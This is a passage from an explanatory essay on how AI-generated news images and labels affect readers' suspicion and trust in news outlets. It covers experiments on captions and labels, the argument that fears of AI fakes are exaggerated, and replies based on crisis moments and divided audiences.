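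Adena and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of suspecting a picture from any earlier dislike of the outlet, using the randomly assigned label and photo credit. The label raised the share of people who identified the AI image as AI by about 6 points, and the credit lowered the share who thought the real photograph was AI by about 4. People who suspected a picture because of these captions rated the outlet's quality lower. The effect on newsletter requests pointed the same way but was too imprecise to support a conclusion. These estimates are rough because the captions changed few people's minds, but they support the idea that the suspicion itself causes some of the harm.

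One participant wrongly concluded from the label that the whole article was AI-generated. Labeling one AI illustration may lead some readers to doubt the reporting beside it. An outlet could avoid this by hiding its use of AI, but its readers would have good reason to be angry if they found out.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that the worry is overblown because generative AI would make little difference to how much false information people believe. They said that people who want false stories can already find more than they have time to read, while most other people get most of their news from established outlets and seldom see false stories. A fake also doesn't need to be realistic, because a real photograph with a false caption works well and costs nothing. The last point has held up, since false captions were still far more common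 than AI-generated images in the flagged posts that Chrysidis and colleagues studied.

*Echoes of Doubt* cites Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), who found that people come across misinformation online less often than is commonly assumed, although public concern about it is fairly high. They also argued that persuading people to believe reliable news would do more good than persuading them to reject false news.

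When most news is true, a small rise in general suspicion can outweigh the benefit of spotting fakes. Suppose a reader sees 100 news items, 95 true and 5 false, and believes 70 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones. She holds two false beliefs. A perfect lesson in spotting fakes would remove both. But if the lesson also made her more suspicious in general, so that she believed only 67 percent of the true items, she would lose nearly three true beliefs and be worse informed than before.

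This argument is usually an answer to people who worry that fakes will deceive the public, and it is much less reassuring about suspicion. If most news is accurate, small losses of trust in accurate outlets do more harm than the fakes themselves. The evidence from Munich suggests that AI images cause a very small loss, at least among loyal readers. Altay and his colleagues could add that a lesson about fakes lowered trust in Munich and an alarmist article lowered it among Dutch readers, so people who warn about AI may do as much damage as people who misuse it.

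The main reply is that averages over a year and a whole population can hide serious harm. Over a year, five percent of a reader's news may be false, but in the first hour after the harbour blast she might see twenty posts, eight of them false, while the newspaper has published nothing. Those posts barely change the yearly figure, but they may affect whether she drives her children out of town and what she thinks of the newspaper when it contradicts them.

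A fake can also raise some readers' trust while lowering others'. If it makes 90 percent of a newspaper's readers trust the paper 1 point more, because they saw it get the story right, and makes the other 10 percent trust it 9 points less, the average does not change. A similar split may explain the flat newsletter figures in the British experiment, where people who believed the picture was AI and people who believed it was real differed by about 10 points.

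So far, researchers who have looked for a vulnerable group have not found one. Rasul and colleagues tested whether stories about a lying press had more effect on conservatives, or on people who already distrusted the media, and found no clear difference. Each test included 359 people divided among four stories, so it could have detected only a large difference. The Munich researchers found that the quiz lowered trust in the newspaper about equally among older and younger readers and among men and women, but nearly all of these people subscribed to it. The study therefore mostly missed the readers most likely to turn against an accurate newspaper, who don't subscribe to it, answer its surveys or click on its quizzes.

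A small group can also do a lot of damage without changing average trust. In January 2026, when thousands of posts attacked the publisher of the *Star Tribune* over an AI-generated face, visits to the newspaper's website more than doubled.
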